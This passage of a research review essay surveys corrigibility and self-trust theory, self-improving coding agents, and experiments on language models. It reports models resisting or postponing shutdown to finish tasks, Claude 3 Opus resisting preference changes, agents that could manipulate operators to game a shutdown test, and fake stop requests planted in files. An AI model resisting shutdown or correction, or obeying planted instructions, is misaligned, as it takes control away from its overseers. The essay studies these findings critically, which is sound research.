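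They hoped to replace these idealised probabilities with a version of logical induction. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an updateless agent, which acts on what it would have committed to at the start, would be basing its decisions on unreliable beliefs. Demski and Martín Soto had worked out a version of UDT for such an agent in 2023, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

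### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

Demski followed up with *Communication & Trust*. According to the *Understanding Trust project update*, the first paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects were certain, while the new one gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* attempts a larger change. It first lets the agent underestimate its best later choice by some amount ε. This error does not grow in the proof, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. The manuscript then argues that the average error approaches zero for an agent that learns over many rounds. It treats the errors in two of the other assumptions the same way.

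The manuscript drops the assumption of omniscience but needs others. The agent's estimates have to track the rewards it actually receives, and each self-modification can still fix only one response. The manuscript also relies on extra coherence conditions that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would help. Its main result assumes that the probabilities of the agent's choices in one situation don't depend on its choices in another. Designers can drop this condition if the agent commits to trying every combination of choices infinitely often. They can also replace it with a weaker one, but the agent may then miss the best policy.

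A small average error still allows large mistakes. If the agent overestimates the value of a self-modification by 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and makes no error in the other rounds, its average error after 1,000 rounds is only 0.004. But acting on one of those errors could permanently change how the agent makes decisions. Demski and colleagues had already noted that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

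More recently, Demski has put less emphasis on perfecting decision theory. He now models human scientific progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. This question also grew out of tiling, but the trusting agent is no longer an earlier version of the one it trusts.

### From proofs to tests

The Gödel machine is closely related to the tiling problem but did not come from it, since Jürgen Schmidhuber described the machine in 2003, ten years before the tiling draft. It is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. If the rewritten machine will also act on proofs, the original faces the Löbian obstacle.

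The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) dropped the requirement of proof as impossible in practice. Instead, it tests changes to its own code on coding benchmarks, which are sets of programming problems with automatic checks. Systems of this kind grow a family tree of coding agents. They choose an agent, usually one of the highest-scoring, let it edit its own code, test the new version and add it to the tree.

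In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's own score does not reliably predict how well its descendants will score. Suppose one agent solves 50 per cent of the problems but its descendants average 45 per cent, while another solves 40 per cent and its descendants average 55. A search that uses only the agents' own scores would build on the first, even though the second has better descendants. Their system instead estimates an agent's promise from the combined scores of its descendants.

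Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues prove that in their setting, under certain assumptions, knowing this quantity exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, their system has to estimate it. They report that the system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using less computing time. Their best agent developed its code with GPT-5 mini. When they ran it with GPT-5 on a related benchmark, it matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

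A system that tests its changes can still accept bad ones by luck. If it tries 100 useless changes and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking helpful, it will accept about five. Checking the results after every trial and stopping when they look good makes such mistakes more likely. The Statistical Gödel Machine, proposed in 2025, uses tests that remain valid however often the system checks the data. It also limits the total chance of accepting any bad change, because it treats each accepted change as irreversible.

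*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on this idea. Its system, SEA, keeps the language model fixed and changes only a small component that steers the model and the software around it. Each change needs a statistical certificate that counts against a fixed error budget. On 52 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the full set of methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each result comes from a single run, so chance could explain some of the gain, and the choice of language model mattered more than the self-improvement methods.

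The paper proves no new bounds. It takes statistical guarantees from settings where the data and the evaluator don't depend on the learner, and conjectures, but does not prove, that they still hold in a self-modifying system. If a guarantee's assumptions fail, the guarantee may still hold, but the certificate no longer proves that it does.

These systems descend from the Gödel machine, and there is no sign that the tiling problem led to any of them.

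### Do goals survive many rewrites?

The results so far suggest that proof was the wrong thing to demand. Fallenstein and Kumar needed large infinite cardinals to justify trust in a successor, and they didn't build a self-modifying system. Coding agents, by contrast, have improved themselves by trial and error, so a designer who wants better code has little reason to wait for a proof.

But the tiling problem was about whether a successor would pursue the same goal, and a coding benchmark measures only how many problems an agent solves. An agent that became better at coding and also less willing to accept correction would pass. If each accepted rewrite had a 1 per cent chance of altering the agent's goals without affecting its score, the chance of at least one such change in 100 rewrites would be about 63 per cent. Statistical certificates could also cover an agent's goals, but only if designers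 had a reliable way to test them.

Wang and colleagues' result also suggests caution, since even an agent's coding ability turned out to be a poor guide to how well its descendants would do. Building and testing descendants can improve the estimate. That works for coding agents in a controlled setting but is much less attractive if a single bad successor could do irreversible harm.

SEA avoids part of the tiling problem by keeping the underlying model fixed and using certificates to control which changes go through. Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system could do something similar by refusing any change to its proof checker. Keeping these parts fixed is sensible as long as they are good enough. If designers let the system replace its model or the rule for accepting changes, they again need a reason to trust the replacement.

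Theory has not settled whether goals survive either. Researchers have argued since at least Schmidhuber in 2007 and Steve Omohundro in 2008 that an agent should not want to change its utility function, because its future self would then do worse by its current standards. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* points out that the argument depends on assumptions that many learning agents violate, including Q-learning agents. Like that argument, the theorems of Demski and colleagues are about what an agent prefers. An agent with no wish to change its goals could still lose them through a faulty rewrite or further training.

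## Do the theorems describe today's AI systems?

The agents in these theorems are mathematical objects with stated preferences. Today's most capable AI systems run on large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Nobody writes a utility function for them. Researchers have studied how these models behave when someone tries to stop them and, separately, whether their choices meet the theorems' conditions on preferences.

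### An interrupted list of problems

The best-known shutdown experiment is Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish's *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). As Thorstad summarises it, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

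Telling the models to allow a shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and 0 in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when it was told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that the instruction took priority over everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. In 2025, they ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, but told the models that shutdown took priority and that they could comply by continuing to request problems. All resistance disappeared. The models still complied when told that a newer model would replace them, and when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. The experiment didn't include Grok 4, which had been the hardest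 to get to comply.

These results are evidence against a drive to survive, but the theory doesn't require one. A model that avoids shutdown to finish some maths problems behaves much like the depot program that cut its wire to sort more parcels.

A model that complies once it has clearer instructions doesn't contradict the theory either. Thornley's First Theorem starts from the agent's preference about being stopped, which an instruction can change. Compliance and noncompliance are therefore both compatible with the theorem unless someone measures that preference separately. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that leaves the button alone from one that causes it to be pressed, because a model complied by making the request that shut it down.

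Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too, but he denies that we can learn much about catastrophes from this. His reasons are that the experiment involved one harmless task, that clearer instructions reduced resistance, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. The effect of clearer instructions is only partly reassuring, because operators have to foresee a conflict before they can write an instruction that settles it. Before the instructions were clarified, all three of the most capable models usually resisted.

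### Stopping an agent at work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested newer models on ordinary programming work. Each test cuts off a recording of an agent partway through a task, inserts a request to stop and asks a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. It can also first check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from its operator.

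The experiment covered seven models and six kinds of request, from a plain order to stop to a warning that the computing budget was nearly used up. Each request was inserted at ten points in 50 recordings from each of three collections, making 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks) and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents).

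Earlier runs without the signature check produced much more non-compliance in most models. In a further test, the team hid fake shutdown requests in files and data that the agent had to read, where the right response is to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
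|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

If a model can't verify that a stop request is genuine, an attacker can easily stop it if it always obeys, and it will sometimes ignore its operator if it is suspicious. Fable 5 obeyed one fake request but kept working after almost a quarter of the genuine ones. Once it could check signatures, it complied with every genuine request. A high rate of "resistance" in a model like this may mostly be caution about fake requests.

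Caution doesn't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, although these cases made up less than 1 per cent of all SWE-chat tests. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. Another model labelled the reasons given in each failure. On SWE-chat, the tested model put the task first in about a quarter of the failures and called the request suspicious in a fifth. In almost another fifth, it agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. These labels describe what the models wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour.

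Failure rates also varied with the point of interruption, rising in one case and falling in another. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of a recording to 6.1 per cent near the end, where more of its responses included a claim that the work was nearly done. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, largely because it labelled fewer of the later requests suspicious.

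Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Average scores were above 0.94 for both benchmarks. SWE-chat averaged 0.79, about the same as real transcripts. The failure rate on SWE-chat was between those on the two benchmarks, so there is no sign that the benchmarks made the models look especially obedient.

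But *ShutdownMod* tests whether a model shuts down when told to, while Thornley's theorems are about preventing or causing the button press. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to shut down would get a perfect score. The tests also cover only tasks that a user has assigned, whereas the 2015 paper was about agents whose programmers had given them the wrong goals.

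### Are models' preferences consistent?

To find out what a model prefers, researchers usually make it choose between two options repeatedly, changing the order and wording. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model violates Transitivity if its preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. A utility function also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

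Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied a stricter test to seven open-weight models. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If it has a single ranking and its inconsistencies are independent random noise, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models failed this test by more than chance could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. The two studies can both be right, because a model that picked A over C 75 per cent of the time would fail this test without creating a cycle.

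Real cycles also appeared. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car would hit, it sacrificed a male athlete to spare a male executive, the executive to spare an old woman, and the old woman to spare the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones for different answers. Majority votes can form cycles in the same way, even when each voter's ranking is consistent. In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking.

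The same pattern appeared when the models compared the populations of American cities, so not all of this inconsistency is about values. In the rankings inferred from DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver came third in two and forty-first in the main one, which suggests muddled knowledge of Denver.

Consistency also depends on the subject. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described only by their expected return and risk. Scores for transitivity ranged from 0.857 to a perfect 1. Moral choices were less consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on twelve sets of moral scenarios each. A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 results, but in only 8 did the model follow its ranking at least nine times out of ten. GPT-5.2 did best. A ranking fitted 10 of its 12 sets, 6 of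 them decisively.

### Completeness and irrelevant options

Completeness is harder to test, because a forced choice between "A" and "B" doesn't show whether a model ranks them at all. Mazeika and colleagues, who used forced choices, found that larger models chose more decisively and took this as a sign of growing completeness. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, between 48 and 100 per cent of the answers were neutral, depending on the model.

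That doesn't show that the preferences are incomplete, since "equal" may mean indifference, which Completeness allows, and "depends" may be a request for more detail. A better test, as with Thornley's ice cream lover, would be to improve one of the two options slightly and see whether the model's choices stay random. The "completeness" scores that Buchanan and Foster report measure only whether a model replies with one of the listed options.

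Their results are more directly relevant to Option Set Independence, the condition that a preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. They added a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the other two. This should not have changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two over the other, but the models' independence scores ranged from 0.92 down to 0.12. Thornley's condition is weaker, because it concerns which option the agent prefers and not how strongly. The rankings stayed fairly stable, and a change in strength affected the choice only when the two options were nearly equal. So a score of 0.12 doesn't mean that a model breaks Thornley's condition 88 per cent of the time.

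### Do models act on their preferences?

The theorems also assume that an agent acts on what it prefers, and there is some evidence that AI models do. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models, more than smaller ones, valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. They also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility only slightly more than 60 per cent of the time.

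Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to use measured preferences as rewards. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other offered one it had ranked low. A panel of other models compared the two resulting texts without seeing the offers. If the offer made no difference, the texts from each version would win half the time.

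| Version of the prompt | Share of comparisons it won | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Offers an outcome the model prefers | 51.2% | An outcome it ranks low |
| Urges the model to do its best | 76.8% | No such appeal |
| Calls the model "world-class" | 61.2% | Calling it "skilled" |
| Offers to fund a harmful cause | 40.5% | No sponsor |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference, though a small effect would fall within the margin of error. The models did take the sponsor into account, since they wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. A direct instruction had a large effect, as in the shutdown experiments.

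*Utility Engineering* also found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had flipped, especially strongly held ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. A model can give such a future low utility and still do nothing to avoid it, so the finding doesn't establish the resistance to correction that worried Soares and colleagues.

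### When would the theorems apply?

A theorem about agents with consistent preferences doesn't predict how a model with inconsistent preferences will behave. Such a model is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, but its inconsistency doesn't make it safe either. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with more than a tenth of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2, and operators would have to deal with that whether or not the model has a utility function.

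Most of the preference studies also measure preferences that have little to do with shutdown. A model could rank jokes inconsistently and still have a clear preference for finishing its task over being stopped. A more direct test would measure that preference in a particular situation, give the model a harmless way to influence the shutdown in the same situation, and see whether its action matches. The First Theorem would be a useful guide to that model if the two matched across many tasks and instructions. Consistent rankings would not be enough if the model's actions differed from its stated preferences, as Zhou and Ackerman found.

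Future systems may come closer to the theorems' premises. The trends in *Utility Engineering* suggest this, although the models it studied are now old. Developers also have a commercial reason to move in this direction, since Buchanan and Foster point out that a trading partner could repeatedly take money from a financial agent with circular preferences. They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to follow a utility function with a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target. So developers can already instil something like a utility function, at least for one narrow kind of decision.

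But greater capability doesn't guarantee a single ranking. Gemma 4 31B, one of the larger models that Chawla and colleagues tested, had one ranking for the runaway-car dilemmas but about three for jokes. And if Thornley is right that an agent can avoid exploitation without completing its preferences, the commercial pressure may remove preference cycles but leave the gaps. Developers could also train for gaps, as Thornley proposes with POST.

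## How have reviewers and the researchers themselves judged this work?

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had to judge the relevance of MIRI's research when deciding how much money to give it. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff, and MIRI chose five. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on proof-checking software, which came out of the tiling problem. The other four were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and included an early, unpublished version of logical induction. None was about shutdown, so the review is not evidence for or against the 2015 corrigibility paper.

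Soares counted twelve reviewers. Four were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The others were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper had only one outside reviewer because few people had the right background. Logical induction had none because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, heard a presentation of it instead. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

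### What the reviewers thought of the papers

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did best in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). As far as the outside reviewer knew, theirs was the first working system for reasoning about programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs, to any chosen depth. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar did not seem to have built a proof checker that could run inside the logic, which a self-updating program would need.

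Two of the advisers were less convinced that the paper mattered for safety. One called it a meaningful step but doubted that self-trust would be a serious problem for practical AI systems, which could judge their own reliability from experience, as people do. The other thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than most safety research. This adviser saw easier ways around the Löbian obstacle, such as adding enough axioms for any fixed number of generations or letting an agent improve only certain parts of itself.

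Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and found it didn't help. A fixed number of generations would help in a sense, but MIRI had no logic-based agent it wanted to run. It was studying self-trust because the best existing models of reasoning could not handle it, and hoped to learn why. Soares also agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't have the same problem. He and the more favourable adviser therefore disagreed less about the obstacle than about whether people could make a very capable system safe without a theory of how it reasons.

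The reviews of two papers on mathematical uncertainty were harsher. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) presents an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical statements approach a consistent set of values. One outside reviewer noted that its running time is doubly exponential. If it took 2^(2^n) steps, it would need about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6. The reviewer also suspected that nobody could work out how close an estimate was to its final value. An adviser added that the algorithm could treat an unproved statement as certain, as long as more computing time would correct the mistake. Soares answered that the existing ideal methods could not run on any computer, so a doubly exponential one was progress.

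*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) is about predicting the results of computations that may take longer and longer to finish. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem but suspected it could be repaired with considerable effort. Another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. Soares also agreed that neither paper was especially compelling on its own. He was interested in them because the obvious methods in the two papers conflicted. Attempts to combine the methods' advantages led to logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work. No outside expert had reviewed logical induction.

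### How informative were the reviews?

Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was right, a lukewarm review would be only weak evidence about the quality of the research.

Soares had also given Fallenstein and Kumar's paper a 10 per cent chance of a good outside review, a 65 per cent chance of a "meh" and a 25 per cent chance of a bad one, which was too pessimistic for what turned out to be the best paper. He was too confident about the result on delayed predictions, whose proof had gaps. He had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone found it to be incorrect, apart from typos. The favourable review of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper also counts against MIRI's general warning, because it shows that an outsider could recognise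 difficult work on an unusual question.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. It also tentatively concluded that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It compared the total output to one to three years of work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. Its advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced AI that transformed society within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable systems are built with deep learning, which strengthens this objection.

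Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 despite its "strong reservations", so the grant was not an endorsement of the theorems. One reason for the grant was that Open Philanthropy doubted its own assessment, since few people were clearly qualified to judge this research. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, also tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also wanted to support a greater variety of approaches, recognise MIRI's early writing about alignment, and compensate its staff for their time on the review.

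### Dewey's 10 per cent

In 2017, Dewey published his own assessment of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's term for the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. This research includes the work on self-trust and mathematical uncertainty. He estimated a 20 per cent chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI if it matured and there was relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for other research. He was particularly hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

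Dewey had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix a problem in the system or avoid one in its design. He noted that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of this work. He didn't think MIRI's unusual style and distance from universities fully explained this, because corrigibility had attracted more interest, including from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

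He was cautious about judging research by its popularity, and considered MIRI's work on decision theory a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He also thought a 10 per cent chance justified continuing the research at roughly its existing scale, since other funders were likely to neglect it.

Soares replied that MIRI expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many kinds of failure, so it hadn't chosen its problems by matching each one to a particular disaster. He compared the mistakes he had in mind to a decision made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, and this still causes security flaws. The comparison explains why an early choice can matter for decades, but it doesn't resolve Dewey's main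 doubt, which was whether MIRI's theory would help designers make better choices.

### A prize for the shutdown problem

The AI Alignment Awards offered money for new work on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system learns a different goal from the one its developers intended. The contest received 118 entries. Four of its seven main prizes, worth $39,000 in total, went to work on the shutdown problem:

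| Winner | Prize | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | Two theorems about shutdown and a proposal to train agents with incomplete preferences |
| Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | A proof that two desirable conditions conflict |
| Ethan Perez and three co-authors | $6,000 | Tests written by language models, which found that training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown |
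| Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | A proposal to make shutdown valuable to an agent by correcting its beliefs afterwards and perhaps putting it back to work |

Perez had advised the contest, so his co-authors shared the money.

Soares, one of the judges, called Thornley's entry a great start but wanted more on what happens when an agent violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Thornley's later work on POST largely addresses that question. His entry already acknowledged that it might be hard to train an agent not to "manage the news", which is what the 2015 agent does when it builds an arm to press its button after tails.

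Snyder's proof uses a choice between four actions. The numbers below are one way to produce the conflict:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 0.1 | 11 | 1 | 2 |

Snyder's condition on bets requires the agent to prefer the action with the higher expected utility whenever two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, so it must prefer A to B and C to D. Weak indifference requires it to prefer an action that is better both if the agent is shut down and if it isn't, so it must prefer B to C and D to A. Together these preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A.

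An ordinary expected-utility maximiser violates weak indifference, because it prefers A to D even though D is better in both cases. The 2015 agent considers only the utility it expects if nobody presses the button, so it prefers B to A and violates the condition on bets. Thornley's neutral agent does the same if it gives both cases equal weight, since B scores 12 and A scores 10. Soares expected the proof to be useful in this way, for finding out which condition a proposal gives up and how its author justifies doing so. He added that impossibility results have often revealed ways forward by highlighting the important constraints.

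### Had somebody already solved it?

In a discussion of the contest, Holtman argued that the technical problem was already mostly solved. He listed papers he thought people had overlooked, including Armstrong's work on indifference, several of his own designs, and "Safely Interruptible Agents". He also listed the off-switch game, agents that stop and ask a supervisor when they are unsure, and systems that make predictions without acting on them. He thought the 2015 paper had started a myth that corrigibility was extremely hard, and that its correction failed because it used a conditional probability where it needed the counterfactual that causal indifference uses.

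Holtman was right that MIRI had not proved corrigibility impossible, but most of the solutions on his list depend on substantial conditions, such as the physical safeguards in his own 2019 design. Another participant objected that solving a toy problem doesn't tell anyone how to train a real system to behave the same way. Holtman replied that people can only speculate about how hard this will be until somebody builds a system with general, human-level abilities. He remained optimistic, partly because he expected regulators to ban some dangerous designs.

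The two sides also used "corrigibility" differently. When Holtman wrote his 2019 paper, he assumed that readers would connect the word with the 2015 desiderata. Later that year, he found that people used it in many other ways, and he has since avoided it as much as possible in his technical papers. One reader thought his abstract promised that an arbitrarily advanced AI would not resist correction after its release, and considered this an extraordinary claim. But Holtman had proved that a model agent has six formal properties under stated conditions.

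Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, uses "corrigibility" more broadly than the 2015 desiderata do. As Wiblin summarises his view, a corrigible agent obeys the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways, reports things that might be going wrong, and generally keeps those people in control. Holtman's proofs don't establish all of that, and no contest could check for it without a more precise definition. So part of the dispute about whether anyone has solved corrigibility is about which problem the word refers to.

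### What the failed attempts show

In the email that Soares published in 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's first proposal had "completely failed to work" but still counted as a lot of conceptual progress. He expected usable techniques to have very simple cores that would seem obvious in hindsight.

MIRI now draws a more pessimistic lesson from the search. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reproduces parts of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. According to this material, MIRI ran workshops on the problem with various mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody came up with a really good idea. An earlier draft gave the intuitions gained from this process as the real reason MIRI is particularly confident that the problem is hard. MIRI cut that sentence, although according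 to the post it was important and probably belonged in the book.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the workshops were to find a solution if one existed. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the problem has a simple solution. If the workshops had an 80 per cent chance of finding such a solution, their failure should lower that estimate to about 17 per cent. If they had only a 20 per cent chance, it should fall to about 44 per cent. MIRI's own account suggests the chance was fairly low, since MIRI acknowledges that people have put far less effort into this problem than into string theory.

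The search was also narrow. One commenter pointed out that the 2015 paper considers only agents that act like expected-utility maximisers. Another commenter would expect a well-supported claim that the problem is hard to rest on about 20 papers, each weakening the assumptions in a different setting and working out how to avoid the resulting impossibility theorems. Thornley has done some of this work, but his theorems led him to a possible solution.

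MIRI's account also makes the record look worse than it is. It says that one attempted fix leads the agent to terrify its user after every setback so that the user presses the button. The 2015 correction has this problem, but causal indifference removes it. Another commenter thought of a fix within minutes of reading the account, then found that it closely resembled Armstrong's idea with a known repair. These repairs have drawbacks, but a series of partial solutions with different drawbacks is weaker evidence of a deep obstacle than a series of complete failures.

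MIRI also argues that problems in toy models point to similar problems in reality, because the extra complications of the real world don't make anything easier. That isn't always true, since a toy model may leave out something that helps, such as training a system to follow instructions without giving it a utility function. MIRI replies that such training may produce behaviour that looks right in tests but fails once the system becomes much more capable. This is a reasonable concern, but the failed workshops provide little evidence for it because they didn't involve training anything.

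Experiments with current models haven't settled the matter. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and describes this as what informed people had long expected. A commenter objected that later research found similarly capable models that did not behave this way, and accused MIRI of counting resistance as confirmation while dismissing compliance as a sign the models were too weak. Another commenter replied that a model's behaviour in an obviously artificial test reveals nothing about what it would do in a real situation. If so, the test of Claude 3 Opus may not support MIRI's prediction either.

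MIRI's confidence must therefore rest mainly on its general argument that corrigibility conflicts with intelligence. An agent that is good at solving problems is good at getting around obstacles, and its developers' controls are obstacles to many goals. Even within MIRI, people disagree about how strong this argument is. In a comment on the post, Harms writes that he doesn't know whether these pressures would overcome an agent's corrigibility in practice, and doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure they would.

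MIRI now regrets presenting the problem as a choice between normal operation and shutdown. It would have preferred a name like "the preference-learning problem", because it wanted to understand how an agent could let people keep correcting its preferences without manipulating them or removing the correction mechanism. MIRI says it also struggled to get grant-makers and journal editors to understand the problem. Some of them saw simple mathematical puzzles and concluded that MIRI expected AI to be simple and mathematical.

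Few people have worked on the problem since. In May 2016, MIRI announced a second research agenda based on machine learning, which was to take up a significant fraction of its time. Harms later proposed training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, so that no other goal would give it a reason to resist correction. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea. He also said that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

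## When is an impossibility result progress, and when was the problem badly posed?

Thornley uses his theorems' premises as a guide to what designers could change. Researchers in computing and physics have done the same for decades, with very different results.

### Agreement among unreliable computers

A bank that keeps copies of its accounts on several computers needs them to agree on whether a payment went through. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure (one that never uses chance) can guarantee this if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash. They required only that working computers never settle on different answers, adopt any answer that all of them proposed at the start, and each eventually settle on an answer.

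Suppose three computers each propose yes or no. If all three propose no, the answer must be no, and if all three propose yes, it must be yes. If the proposals alone always determined the answer, then as we changed them from no to yes one computer at a time, changing a single computer's proposal would at some point switch the answer. But that computer might crash before sending anything, and the other two could not then tell which proposal it had made. So from at least one starting point, the answer also depends on crashes or on the order in which messages arrive. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson then showed that, because a crashed computer looks just like a slow one, an unlucky order can keep the answer open forever, even if every message eventually arrives.

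Michael Ben-Or dropped determinism in 1983, when an early version of the result was already known. His computers toss coins when their proposals are split. They could in theory disagree forever, but the probability of this is zero as long as most of them keep working. In 1988, Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer instead assumed that messages eventually start arriving within some time limit, although nobody knows when. Their computers never give conflicting answers, and they finish once messages are arriving within the limit. Many databases now use methods that work this way. The theorem still holds, and it explains why all these methods need either chance or some assumption about timing.

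### Programs that hide their workings

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code doesn't reveal how it works. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues studied a strict version, which required that anyone with the rewritten code could learn no more from it in a reasonable amount of time than someone who could only give the program inputs and see the outputs.

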